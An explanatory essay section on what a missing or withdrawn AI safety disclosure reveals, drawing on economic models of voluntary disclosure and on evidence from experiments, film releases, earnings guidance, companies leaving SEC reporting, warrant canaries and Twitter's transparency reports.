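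## What economic theory says silence reveals

Outsiders rarely see the discussions behind a missing report or a deleted promise, so they have to infer the reason from what the developer did. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually with salespeople or company managers in mind. They ask what a buyer should conclude when a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses not to. Their first answer was that the buyer should assume the worst. They later modeled ordinary circumstances in which this conclusion is too harsh, and several of those circumstances apply to AI developers.

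### Why a buyer might assume the worst

Economists call the original argument unravelling. If disclosure is free and buyers can check it, every seller except the worst discloses, so buyers assume a silent seller is the worst.

Suppose many developers have each tested a model. Each model's safety is a number between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and every value is equally likely. A developer can publish its model's number or stay silent, but it can't lie, and it wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

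1. If every developer stays silent, readers expect the average, 0.5. Developers with higher numbers would look better by publishing, so they publish.
2. Readers now know that the silent developers are all below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore publish too.
3. The average of the remaining developers falls to 0.125, and those above that publish.

This continues down to zero, because if the silent developers are those below some number x, their average is x/2, and every developer between x/2 and x would rather publish. Only a developer at 0 gains nothing by publishing.

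The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Grossman's buyer would have guessed a figure just below two, which was Anthropic's private central estimate.

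In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In one version, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads only the summary of a 300-page system card could reasonably assume that the facts left out are no better than the worst one in the summary.

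### What the argument assumes

Unravelling depends on several conditions:

- The developer has the results, and readers know that it has them.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- The developer can't lie, because readers can check what it publishes.
- Readers notice when something is missing and draw the sceptical conclusion.
- The developer benefits from looking safe, and everyone agrees on which results are better.

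Grossman limited his argument to claims that an outsider can verify easily. The number of oranges in a box qualifies, but a promise that a product will make the buyer happy does not. Many safety results fall in between, because outsiders can't rerun tests that need internal logs or an unguarded model. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the tested model is the one customers use. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a model's owner may have a commercial reason to give evaluators one version and customers another. A true result about the first version could then mislead readers about the second.

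Readers noticed at once that GPT-4.1 had no system card, but they are less likely to notice one test missing from a long document. In Milgrom's basic model, a buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody outside an AI developer can verify that it has reported everything it knows.

The incentive to look safe is also uncertain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which businesses that build on a provider's AI model bear costs related to its safety, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. The paper addresses how much providers invest in safety, not what they publish, but it suggests that pressure to disclose might come from these businesses, provided they can tell a safer model from a less safe one.

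Wan and colleagues found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle of their 2025 transparency index. They suggest that big companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, a developer benefits from publishing enough to avoid embarrassment but gains little by publishing more, so unravelling stops partway.

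### When publishing has a cost

Suppose publishing costs the developer an amount c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through a version of this model, which the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Developers above some cut-off T publish and the rest stay silent. At the cut-off, a developer does equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets T minus the cost. If it stays silent, readers assume the average of everyone below T, which is T/2. Therefore:

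T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

With c = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2. Readers can infer that a silent developer's number is between 0 and 0.2, and their best guess is 0.1. With c = 0.3, the cut-off rises to 0.6, so some silent developers have safer models than the industry average. Once c reaches 0.5, nobody publishes, so readers learn nothing from silence.

Smith thinks disclosure costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a company clearly has the information, as when firms redact contracts they must file with a regulator. This is also the better starting point for a lab known to test its flagship models. The lab's silence is bad news about the results, but how bad depends on what it would lose by publishing.

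Putting a report on a website costs almost nothing, so the disclosure cost c mostly represents the consequences of publication. Competitors may learn from the details, attackers may learn how the safeguards work, and plaintiffs may use the results in a lawsuit. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted legal protection for companies that disclose risks early. They also supported giving detailed threat scenarios only to trusted bodies and broader findings to everyone else. Both proposals would lower c, making any remaining silence more suspicious.

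Publishing cyber results may help attackers less as AI improves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that can find flaws in software. Publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. But as AI makes the search for flaws nearly free, attackers find them with or without publication, so secrecy protects less. This would weaken one common reason for withholding cyber results. It applies less well to biology, where a would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

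Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a later finding of Verrecchia's that the cut-off for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding it then does more damage. A developer whose tests give ambiguous results therefore loses less by staying silent than one with a clear number.

### Costs that outsiders can't see

The formula T = 2c assumes that every developer faces the same cost and that readers know it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, each company knows its own cost, while outsiders know only how costs vary.

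For example, suppose half the developers have no cost of publishing and half have a cost of 0.2, so the average is still 0.1. Readers can't tell which kind a silent developer is. The cut-off becomes about 0.14 for developers with no cost and 0.34 for the others. A developer at 0.30 with the higher cost therefore stays silent, while one at 0.15 with no cost publishes. Readers who ranked the two by openness would put them in the wrong order. The share of developers that publish also falls, from 80% to about 76%, because silence now looks a little less bad.

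Bertomeu and colleagues also reject the common claim that any disclosure cost stops unravelling. Full disclosure can survive when disastrous outcomes are fairly common, because a company with merely poor results will disclose them despite the cost to show that they aren't disastrous. This seems to apply to AI safety, where the worst outcomes developers test for are catastrophes, but a company has this incentive only if the people whose opinions it cares about would punish it for a possible catastrophe. Customers may not, particularly if most of the harm would fall on others.

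The same facts can support more than one reasonable interpretation of silence. In one example, firms come from a weaker and a stronger group, and disclosure costs 3. Investors could value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and each value would be consistent with how firms respond to it. At the lowest value, most strong firms pay to disclose, so the silent firms are mainly weak and the low value is justified. At the highest, many strong firms stay silent too, which raises the average value of the silent group. Readers therefore need to know whether good developers usually disclose before they judge a silent one.

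### Deciding before the results are in

Costs also give a company a reason to tie its hands. In the example with c = 0.1, readers' estimates average 0.5 across all developers, whether or not anyone publishes. Publishing moves credit from the less safe developers to the safer ones, but 80% of developers pay 0.1 for it, an average loss of 0.08. Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. (Society might prefer the opposite, because the information can be useful to others.)

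If a developer decides, before it knows its test results, not to publish them, its silence reveals nothing about them. Anthropic gave notice that it planned to drop a DNA-design test, so the test's absence from its next card will be weak evidence of a bad score. OpenAI gave notice about GPT-4.1 only at release, when it would already have known the results of any tests it had run.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a formal example of why the commitment has to come first. An AI system learns whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. If the defender is strong, the system has an incentive to disclose this because the attacker will then stay away. The attacker can therefore infer weakness from silence. The paper shows that an informed AI can leave a defender worse off on average than no AI at all, and that committing in advance to reveal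 nothing would avoid the problem.

The sender in that model is an AI system, not a company, but the example is relevant to what developers publish about their safeguards, because some readers want to defeat them. If only developers with strong protections described them, attackers could infer from silence which developers had weak ones. An industry rule against describing certain defences in detail would be safer than letting each company choose, as long as someone trustworthy could inspect those defences in private.

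### When the developer may have nothing to publish

Sometimes a developer stays silent because it has no results. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that even when releasing information would cost a firm nothing, its manager may withhold it because investors can't be sure the manager has any. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

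Let p be the probability that a developer has evidence. Publishing is free again, but a developer without evidence can't prove that it has none. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of developer. Those without evidence are average, at 0.5. Those with evidence below the cut-off x average x/2. A developer at the cut-off has to do equally well by publishing x or by taking the average of the whole silent group:

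x = [(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·x]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x = (1 − p)/2

| Chance that the developer has evidence (p) | Cut-off, and average safety of silent developers | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

At p = 0.5, most silent developers have no results to disclose, and readers should think only slightly less of them than of the average developer. At p = 0.99, silence is nearly as damning as in the original argument. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the cut-off by more than half. If a developer is known for testing everything, readers have little reason to believe it is silent because it has no results.

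The right value of p depends on which result is missing. It must be close to 1 for biology tests on a leading lab's new flagship, but it may be much lower for a particular test on a minor update. In its first answer about the February 2026 Deep Think update, Google implied that there might be no new results to publish. In its second, Google revealed that there were some, which effectively moved p to 1.

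The model assumes that whether a developer has evidence is a matter of chance, but developers choose which tests to run, and one that expects an embarrassing score can avoid it by not running the test. The model would treat that developer as average, which is too generous if it had promised to test. A developer can also state that it hasn't run a test, as xAI did for radiological and nuclear capabilities in its Grok 4 card. Outsiders can't verify such a statement, but few companies would falsely admit to not running a test.

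A developer may lack evidence to disclose and also face a cost for disclosing it, and Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines the two. If the probability of having evidence is p = 0.9 and the cost of disclosure is c = 0.1, the cut-off below which a developer stays silent is about 0.35. The possible lack of evidence alone would give 0.24, and the cost alone would give 0.20. When both are present, readers who allow for only one will judge silence too harshly.

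### Stopping compared with never starting

A developer that has never published a safety report may have no tests, or may face unusually high costs. If a developer that published last year now stops, something has probably changed, because last year's report showed that it could run the tests and bear the cost of publishing the results.

*Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2008) studied companies that decide repeatedly whether to disclose. It concluded that a company that discloses voluntarily implicitly commits to similar disclosures later. As Smith explains, a firm in the model that has information in one period is more likely to have it in the next. Investors who have seen one disclosure therefore expect another, and take its absence more seriously. A later study of managers' forecasts, *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*,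 found a pattern consistent with this.

The table above shows how large the difference can be. Suppose readers put p at 0.5 for a developer that has never published and at 0.99 for one that published last year. If both now say nothing, readers should estimate the first developer's number at 0.41 and the second's at 0.09. A developer whose true number is 0.3 would therefore be better off staying silent if it had never published, but better off publishing if it had published last year.

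By this reasoning, readers could infer more from OpenAI's silence on GPT-4.1 than from xAI's initial silence on Grok 4, because only OpenAI had published a card for its previous model. That doesn't make OpenAI's decision worse. GPT-4.1 was also less capable, so readers already had less reason to expect dangerous results.

Past disclosure also makes gaps easier to identify. An old card names the tests, so readers can see which one has disappeared. The first omission provides most of the information, because once a developer has skipped several reports in a row, readers no longer expect them and learn little from another omission.

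Einhorn and Ziv point out that, as a result, firms become less willing to start disclosing. A young AI company that sees others criticised for no longer publishing a test may decide never to publish it. Critics make this problem worse when they attack every reduction in disclosure but ignore companies that disclosed nothing.

### Strong developers that don't bother

Sometimes the best sender stays silent because it doesn't need to prove itself, which economists call countersignalling. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) illustrates this with a job interview. Applicants are weak, average or strong, in equal numbers, and worth 100, 600 or 900 to the employer. Average and strong applicants have good school grades they could mention. The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who always praises strong workers, never praises weak ones and praises average ones half the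 time.

Suppose the interviewer believes that only average applicants mention their grades. If an average applicant keeps quiet, the interviewer will take them for strong half the time and weak the other half. Keeping quiet is therefore worth 500 on average to that applicant, less than the 600 from mentioning grades. A strong applicant can rely on the boss and gets 900 by keeping quiet. The strong and the weak therefore both say nothing, and the interviewer's belief is correct.

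A developer could plausibly behave like the strong applicant if outsiders already had good evidence about its models. But developers usually control outside testers' access, so few developers have a source of evidence as dependable as the former boss.

*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) finds that even when the audience can verify good news, strong senders may withhold it if the standard is easy to meet or the audience already thinks well of them. When standards are difficult or finely graded, everyone discloses. This could explain why a respected lab doesn't advertise that its model refuses obviously criminal requests. It is a poor explanation for a missing score on a hard biology test, where a good result would be informative.

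Countersignalling also explains why a developer stops publishing less well than why one never starts. A developer that used to publish would have to explain what new outside evidence had made its own reports unnecessary. If countersignalling were common, the best-regarded developers should also publish the least, but Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades and published the longest card in that summer's comparison.

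### How much one missing report should change a reader's mind

These models show which direction to move in. To decide how far, readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence:

P(troubling | stopped) = P(stopped | troubling) × P(troubling) ÷ P(stopped)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the results are troubling, given that the developer stopped publishing. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

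Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model's results are troubling, and that a developer with troubling results would drop the report half the time. Suppose also that developers drop 10% of reports on harmless models. Out of 100 models, 20 have troubling results and 10 of those lose their reports. Of the 80 harmless models, 8 lose theirs. That makes 18 missing reports, of which 10 conceal something troubling:

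0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 = 56%

Now suppose developers are careless or rushed and drop 40% of reports on harmless models. There are then 42 missing reports, and still only 10 conceal something:

0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.10 ÷ 0.42 = 24%

The reader began at 20%, so the missing report has barely changed the estimate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the bad explanation is true than if it is false. It is 0.50 ÷ 0.10, or 5, in the first case and 0.50 ÷ 0.40, or 1.25, in the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that silence provides no evidence either way.

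When developers often rush releases and omit safety reports, one with something to hide attracts less suspicion by staying silent. Each launch-day report missing in 2025 made the next omission easier to attribute to habit. A company could even benefit from a reputation for being disorganised, because readers would stop drawing conclusions from its silence.

The ratio can also fall below 1. Suppose a developer skips reports mainly for small models, and so drops 20% of reports on harmless models but only 10% on troubling ones. A missing report should then lower the reader's estimate that a model is troubling from 20% to about 11%. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" amounts to a claim of this kind. It is credible to the extent that OpenAI decides which models count as frontier before seeing their safety results.

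The starting estimate matters as much as the ratio. In the first case, a reader who began at 5% would reach only 21%, and one who began at 50% would reach 83%. Two people can therefore agree about how often developers drop reports and still disagree about how to interpret a particular silence, because one already distrusted the company.

A late report can show whether the developer had been silent about bad results for that model. xAI's delayed model card for Grok 4 did contain worrying results, but one case can't show how often silence precedes bad news.

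### Bad results and other explanations

The calculation groups all other explanations together as "harmless". But failure to run the tests, haste, legal caution and changed priorities have different implications, and some of these explanations aren't harmless. They also tend to leave different evidence.

If a developer is hiding bad results, one test should disappear from its reports while similar tests remain, and it may come back when a later model does better. The disappearance of a whole category is more likely to reflect changed priorities, particularly if the developer also removes that category from its policy. For example, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its policy in 2025 gave readers little information about how persuasive its next model was.

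If a developer never ran the tests, nobody, including the developer, knows how the model would score. For someone worried about safety, this can be worse than a moderately bad score, which the company could act on. A late report helps if it gives the dates of the evaluations.

A developer in a hurry usually publishes a report that is late but reasonably complete. The hurry is still a concern, because a developer that had no time to write up its tests may also have had little time to run them.

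Lawyers can recommend vaguer language without seeing any safety results. Legal caution should therefore affect many documents at once, often around the time of a lawsuit or a new law, and remove firm promises and exact figures first. Its effects are hard to separate from those of bad results, since lawyers have more reason to worry when the results are bad. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) assumes that firms weigh the likely penalty before deciding whether to comply with a legal duty to disclose, so silence despite such a duty may mean that the company would rather risk the penalty than publish.

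Developers could help readers tell these explanations apart without publishing the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes questions about whether any evaluations of earlier versions of a model went unreported, when the tests took place, and which legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. Most of the answers would neither reveal trade secrets nor help attackers.

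For questions like these, c is close to zero and p is close to 1, because a company knows whether it ran a test. The original unravelling argument therefore applies almost in full. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro could plausibly have been late for several reasons. There were fewer plausible reasons for Google not to tell Fortune whether government evaluators had received the model, unless an agreement with the evaluators prevented it from answering.

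## Evidence from experiments and from companies outside AI

Economic models differ on how sceptical readers should be when a disclosure is missing, and they can't show how sceptical readers actually are. Economists have studied actual scepticism in laboratory games and among cinema audiences and investors. There are also less clear-cut cases from technology companies, in which an expected statement about secret government orders or content removal stopped appearing. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so its relevance to a missing system card depends on how similar the settings are.

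### Guessing a hidden number

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a simple game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it truthfully to a receiver or shows nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the true number is. Showing the number is free and both players know the rules, so the usual explanations for silence don't apply. If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number above 1, and a receiver who saw nothing would guess 1.

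In practice, senders showed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender showed nothing, and guessed that the number was higher than it was.

A modest error by receivers is enough to keep senders silent. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers guess 1.5, a sender with a 2 does better by showing it. But if receivers guess 2.5, that sender does better by hiding it.

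The researchers also asked the players what they expected each other to do. Senders' expectations about receivers' guesses were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so most withholding was a sensible response to receivers' lenient guesses. Receivers' guesses also matched their stated beliefs, so their errors came from sincerely overestimating silent senders' numbers rather than from careless guessing.

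The problem was much smaller when receivers got repeated feedback. A player who sees a blank, guesses 3 and then learns that the number was 1 will be more suspicious of the next blank. Without this feedback, many players kept guessing too high.

Readers of AI safety reports are more like the players who got no feedback. A developer that leaves out a biology score seldom publishes it later, so readers rarely find out whether they were too trusting. xAI's late model card for Grok 4 gave them one of the few chances to find out. Developers are also well placed to predict readers' reactions, because they can watch how the press and customers respond to each omission.

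The game is a poor guide to how much, or even in which direction, readers misjudge a missing AI safety disclosure. Its receivers knew that the sender had a number and could show it for free. Readers of a system card often don't know whether the company has a result or could publish it for free, and a critic who already distrusts the company may read too much into an omission rather than too little.

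### Films without reviews

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens. When they don't, which is called a cold opening, the first audiences have to decide without reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that cold openings were associated with 10% to 30% more revenue at the domestic box office. Brown and colleagues note in a companion paper that unreviewed films tend to be below average, so audiences should have taken the lack of reviews as a warning. The researchers also found signs of disappointment among fans, as one would expect if some had not done so.

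Studios choose which films to hide from critics, and Brown and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result. A studio might mainly hide horror films whose fans ignore reviews anyway. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found that hidden films earned 15% more at the domestic box office but found no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales. DVD buyers could read reviews and ask friends before they paid. If the hidden films had earned more just because their fans were more loyal, they should have sold better on DVD too.

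Studios used this tactic surprisingly little, withholding only 7% of the films in the draft's sample. The researchers inferred that studios thought audiences were more sophisticated than they were. The senders in the laboratory seem to have judged their readers better. An AI developer could make the studios' mistake and keep publishing because it overestimates how much people would mind a gap. If so, an omission that nobody noticed might encourage it to leave out more.

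The closest equivalent to a film's first audience is a customer who starts using a model on launch day, before a late report appears. The developer gains that customer before any bad news in the report can deter them. But people who see a bad film know it was bad and can warn others. Someone can use a model for a year without learning whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, so word of mouth doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about its safety. Many customers also choose a model for its usefulness, so a missing safety report might not affect sales even if every customer interpreted it correctly.

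### Companies that stopped forecasting their earnings

Many listed US companies publish earnings guidance, a forecast of their own profits. Guidance is voluntary and often regular, so a company that stops giving it resembles a developer that stops publishing model reports. Companies must later report their actual earnings, which gives researchers who study guidance an advantage that nobody studying AI has.

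Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, compared 222 companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance between early 2002 and early 2005 with 676 that continued. A company counted as having stopped if it had given guidance in at least three of the previous four quarters and then gave none for a year.

Houston, Lev and Tucker found that poor performance was the main reason companies stopped. Earnings had been falling at these companies, and the following year was also worse for them than for those that continued. According to the researchers' own summary, the companies that stopped had met or beaten analysts' forecasts 69.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for those that continued. They had missed almost twice as often, but an investor who assumed the worst about every one of them would often have been too harsh.

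The evidence also supported some of the reasons managers give for stopping. Other things being equal, the odds of stopping were about 2.6 times as high after a recent change of chief executive or finance director. Companies were also more likely to stop if their earnings were hard to predict, if they ran a higher risk of being sued, or if fewer of their industry peers gave guidance. These factors correspond roughly to the changed priorities, legal caution and peer practice that might explain a missing AI report.

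Only 26 of the 222 companies announced that they were stopping their forecasts. Twelve of these mentioned the difficulty of forecasting, and ten implied that they wanted to concentrate on the long term. Companies rarely mentioned poor performance. The other 196 stopped without saying so, and researchers had to identify them by checking for missing forecasts.

Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2006), in *Is Silence Golden?*, studied only companies that made an announcement. They searched press releases and conference calls from October 2000 to January 2006 and found 96 such companies, 24 of which kept an annual forecast. These companies, too, had poor share returns in the year before their announcements.

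The companies' shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, after the researchers allowed for surprises in earnings published at the same time. The fall tended to be larger where analysts then cut their forecasts for the next quarter. Investors seem to have treated the announcement mainly as news about profits. But shares in about a third of the companies did not fall.

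Companies that said they were stopping to focus on the long term had a smaller fall, but neither study found much evidence for that explanation. Chen and colleagues found no sign that companies which stopped had more long-term shareholders. Houston and colleagues found no overall rise in long-term investment afterwards, though research spending may have risen at some companies. Giving an attractive reason can apparently soften the reaction even when it isn't the main reason for stopping.

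The two studies also seem to disagree about whether companies replaced the information they had withdrawn:

| | Houston and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that stopped | 222, most without an announcement | 96, all with an announcement |
| How they measured other disclosures | Specific forward-looking statements in four kinds of source | Amount of information in earnings press releases |
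| Change in other disclosures | Fewer on average | More on average |
| Accuracy of analysts' forecasts | Fell | Fell |
| Number of analysts covering the company | Fell, but not clearly for companies that made an announcement | No decrease |

The choice of companies may explain part of the difference, but Houston and colleagues also point out that Chen and colleagues had counted words. When Houston and colleagues instead classified what 97 companies disclosed, they found that 46 disclosed less than before, 30 disclosed more and 21 showed no change. In both studies analysts became less accurate, so any extra text did not make up for the missing number. A developer that drops a test score and publishes a longer system card could likewise leave its readers less well informed.

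By October 2006, 68 of the 222 companies had started giving guidance again, typically after six quarters without it. Houston and colleagues found some evidence that the companies that resumed had been doing better than those that didn't. This fits the idea that a company hiding bad results will resume when its results improve. If an AI developer brings back a test after skipping it for one model, readers have some reason to ask about that model.

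### When others stop too

Companies also copied each other. Coca-Cola stopped giving earnings guidance in December 2002, with a lot of publicity, and an unusually large number of companies stopped in the first half of 2003. At least 13 of the companies Chen and colleagues studied said they were following other companies' practice. Cai, Dhaliwal, Kim and Pan later found that a company was more likely to stop if it shared directors with one that had already stopped, and they designed their study to rule out the explanation that similar companies chose similar directors.

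The US Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to give up quarterly guidance but recognized that stopping could make a company look weak. Houston and colleagues report that it urged a large group of respected, successful companies to stop, so that stopping would no longer suggest trouble, which would lower the likelihood ratio. The same could happen if the most trusted AI developer dropped a disclosure. Its rivals could then cite its example and drop theirs, and readers would learn little from any one developer's decision to stop.

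A shared shock has a similar effect. Many companies withdrew their forecasts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when earnings were too hard to predict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021) argues that these withdrawals were less likely than ordinary decisions to stop forecasting to reflect poor prospects, and notes that some companies had since resumed. This excuse is weaker for AI developers, because a developer that has tested a model already has the result, while an earnings forecast depends on a future that may become unpredictable.

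Investors can underestimate what a company's silence signals, even with their own money at stake. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, found that missing guidance predicted a return of −0.41% around the company's next earnings announcement. If investors had fully accounted for the silence, the share price would have fallen earlier. The study links the error to investors' limited attention and to restrictions on short selling, which make it harder to bet against a company.

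The effect is small, partly because the truth comes out within months. Traders who regularly overvalue silent companies lose money, which gives them a reason to learn. A reader who overestimates the safety of a model with no report may never see the withheld score, and loses no money by being wrong.

Late earnings reports are a closer match for late system cards. According to Rice Business's summary of a 2013 study by Duarte-Silva, Fu, Noe and Ramesh, investors react more mildly to a delay if the company gives an innocent reason, such as a power cut. An explanation may not help a company that can't balance its books. The difference is that investors can often check whether there was a power cut. Google's explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview was also easy to check, but it explained why a detailed report would come later, not why the first card took three weeks.

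### Companies that left securities reporting

Some companies have given up financial reporting altogether. US rules allowed a company with fewer than 300 shareholders on its register to stop filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), even though the public could still trade its shares. A company with thousands of investors could qualify, because a broker counted as one shareholder no matter how many customers it held shares for.

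In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) studied about 480 companies that stopped filing reports with the SEC between 1998 and 2004. Relative to companies of similar size, their shares fell by an average of 7.5% over two days and 9.9% over about two weeks around the news. These falls are larger than those Chen and colleagues found, which is unsurprising because these companies gave up all their SEC reports, not just a forecast. Many also had to leave the main exchanges, although shares that already traded elsewhere fell too.

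Managers usually said they were leaving to save money. This was partly true, since the companies were small and often in financial difficulty. In the researchers' statistical model, the average company had a 2.8% chance of leaving, and moving from a fairly low to a fairly high score on a measure of bankruptcy risk raised that chance by 1.7 percentage points. For a company in difficulty, leaving could be right for its shareholders and still lower the share price, because they learned from it that the company was in worse shape than they had thought.

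But cost wasn't the only reason companies left. Companies with fewer independent directors were more likely to leave, as were those with a lot of spare cash and few good uses for it. Leuz and colleagues infer that some managers and large shareholders wanted less scrutiny so they could keep benefiting at other investors' expense. They also found that few companies kept disclosing information voluntarily after leaving, even on their own websites, where it would have cost very little.

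That last finding suggests a way to test an AI developer's reason for not publishing. If a developer says a full system card takes too much work, it should still be willing to publish the parts that take little work, such as a list of the tests it ran and the scores. If it drops those as well, the work of writing the card is a poor explanation for the missing disclosure.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, made reporting more expensive and exposed managers to heavier penalties. Leuz and colleagues estimate that about ten more companies a month stopped reporting in the period after it passed. The pace slowed when the SEC gave companies more time to comply with the most expensive part. After the Act, financial distress predicted the decision to stop less strongly and spare cash predicted it more strongly, which suggests that some companies were escaping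 the scrutiny as well as the expense.

*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* reports a similar pattern from 2002 to 2008. The foreign companies that left had grown more slowly, needed less capital and had poorer share returns than those that stayed. But departures jumped after the SEC made leaving easier in 2007. Some of these companies had presumably wanted to leave for years, so the timing of their departure reflects the rule change more than their latest results. An AI developer that drops a disclosure just after a promise expires or a law changes may likewise have made the decision much earlier.

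The comparison is also weaker because most companies that left SEC reporting were small and had little need to raise money, whereas leading AI developers need enormous amounts of capital. And developers tend to withdraw one piece of information at a time, so the market's reaction to a company that stops all its reports can't show how anyone should react to one missing test.

### Warrant canaries

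A warrant canary is a published statement that an organisation has received no secret government order. US law can forbid the recipient of such an order to reveal it, so the organisation keeps the statement up while it is true and removes it if an order arrives, hoping that readers will notice.

Librarians were among the first to use warrant canaries, after the Patriot Act of 2001 expanded the government's power to demand records. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, designed signs telling visitors that the FBI had not been there and that they should watch closely for the sign's removal. The storage company rsync.net began publishing a canary online in 2006, and the practice spread after 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed information about government surveillance.

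The best-known case is Reddit's. Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter (an FBI demand for customer records, usually with a gag order), an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published in March 2016, omitted this statement. When users asked about it, chief executive Steve Huffman replied, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other."

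Most observers concluded that Reddit had received an order, and Huffman's reply made an editing mistake unlikely. But they couldn't tell what kind of order it was, how many users it affected or whether Reddit had challenged it.

Other disappearances were harder to interpret. Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, stated that the company had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, and its later reports omitted the statement. Between those reports, the government had changed the rules on how companies could describe national security requests, so Apple may simply have adopted the new format. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phones, removed its canary in 2016 and called this a business decision. Riseup, an email provider for activists, failed to update its canary that autumn. Readers who were suspicious turned out to be right, because Riseup confirmed in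 February 2017 that it had received two sealed warrants.

A coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, set up Canary Watch in early 2015 to track warrant canaries. The project grew from eleven canaries to almost seventy before the coalition closed it in May 2016. The EFF explained that canaries came in too many formats for software to monitor reliably. Some vanished and came back, some went out of date, and some disappeared along with the whole website. Companies under gag orders could not explain a change, so readers had no way to confirm what it meant.

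The disappearance of a warrant canary should be easier to interpret than almost any gap in an AI safety report. A canary makes one narrow claim, takes no effort to repeat, and concerns something the company certainly knows. Its publisher also wants readers to draw a conclusion if it disappears. Even so, Canary Watch couldn't distinguish real warnings from poor maintenance, partly because companies had not agreed on wording or update dates. A missing paragraph in a long system card gives readers much less information.

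Huffman may have been legally unable to explain the change at Reddit, but an AI developer that drops a test is usually free to say why. If the developer refuses to answer a direct question, readers can hold the refusal against it more than they could against Reddit.

### Transparency reports that stopped

Many internet companies publish transparency reports, which count government demands for data and the posts or accounts they have removed. Twitter published its first in 2012 and normally released two a year. Its last full report before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 came out that July and covered the second half of 2021. In April 2023, Twitter published a short post with selected figures for the first half of 2022 and said it was reviewing its approach.

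The new owner had cut about half the staff within weeks, so Twitter may simply have lost the people who compiled the reports. But the missing reports would have covered a change in how often Twitter complied with takedown requests. Twitter had been sending copies of these requests to Lumen, a research database at Harvard. In April 2023 the news site Rest of World used the database to estimate that Twitter's rate of full compliance with requests from governments and courts had risen from around 50% in the year before the takeover to more than 80% after it. Twitter stopped sending requests to Lumen that same month.

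The rise doesn't prove that Twitter dropped its reports to hide it, and a change in the mix of requests could explain some of it. But the case shows why a second record matters. Lumen had copies of the requests, and users knew when Twitter had removed their posts. If an AI developer runs a test in-house and doesn't publish the score, there may be no other record of the result.

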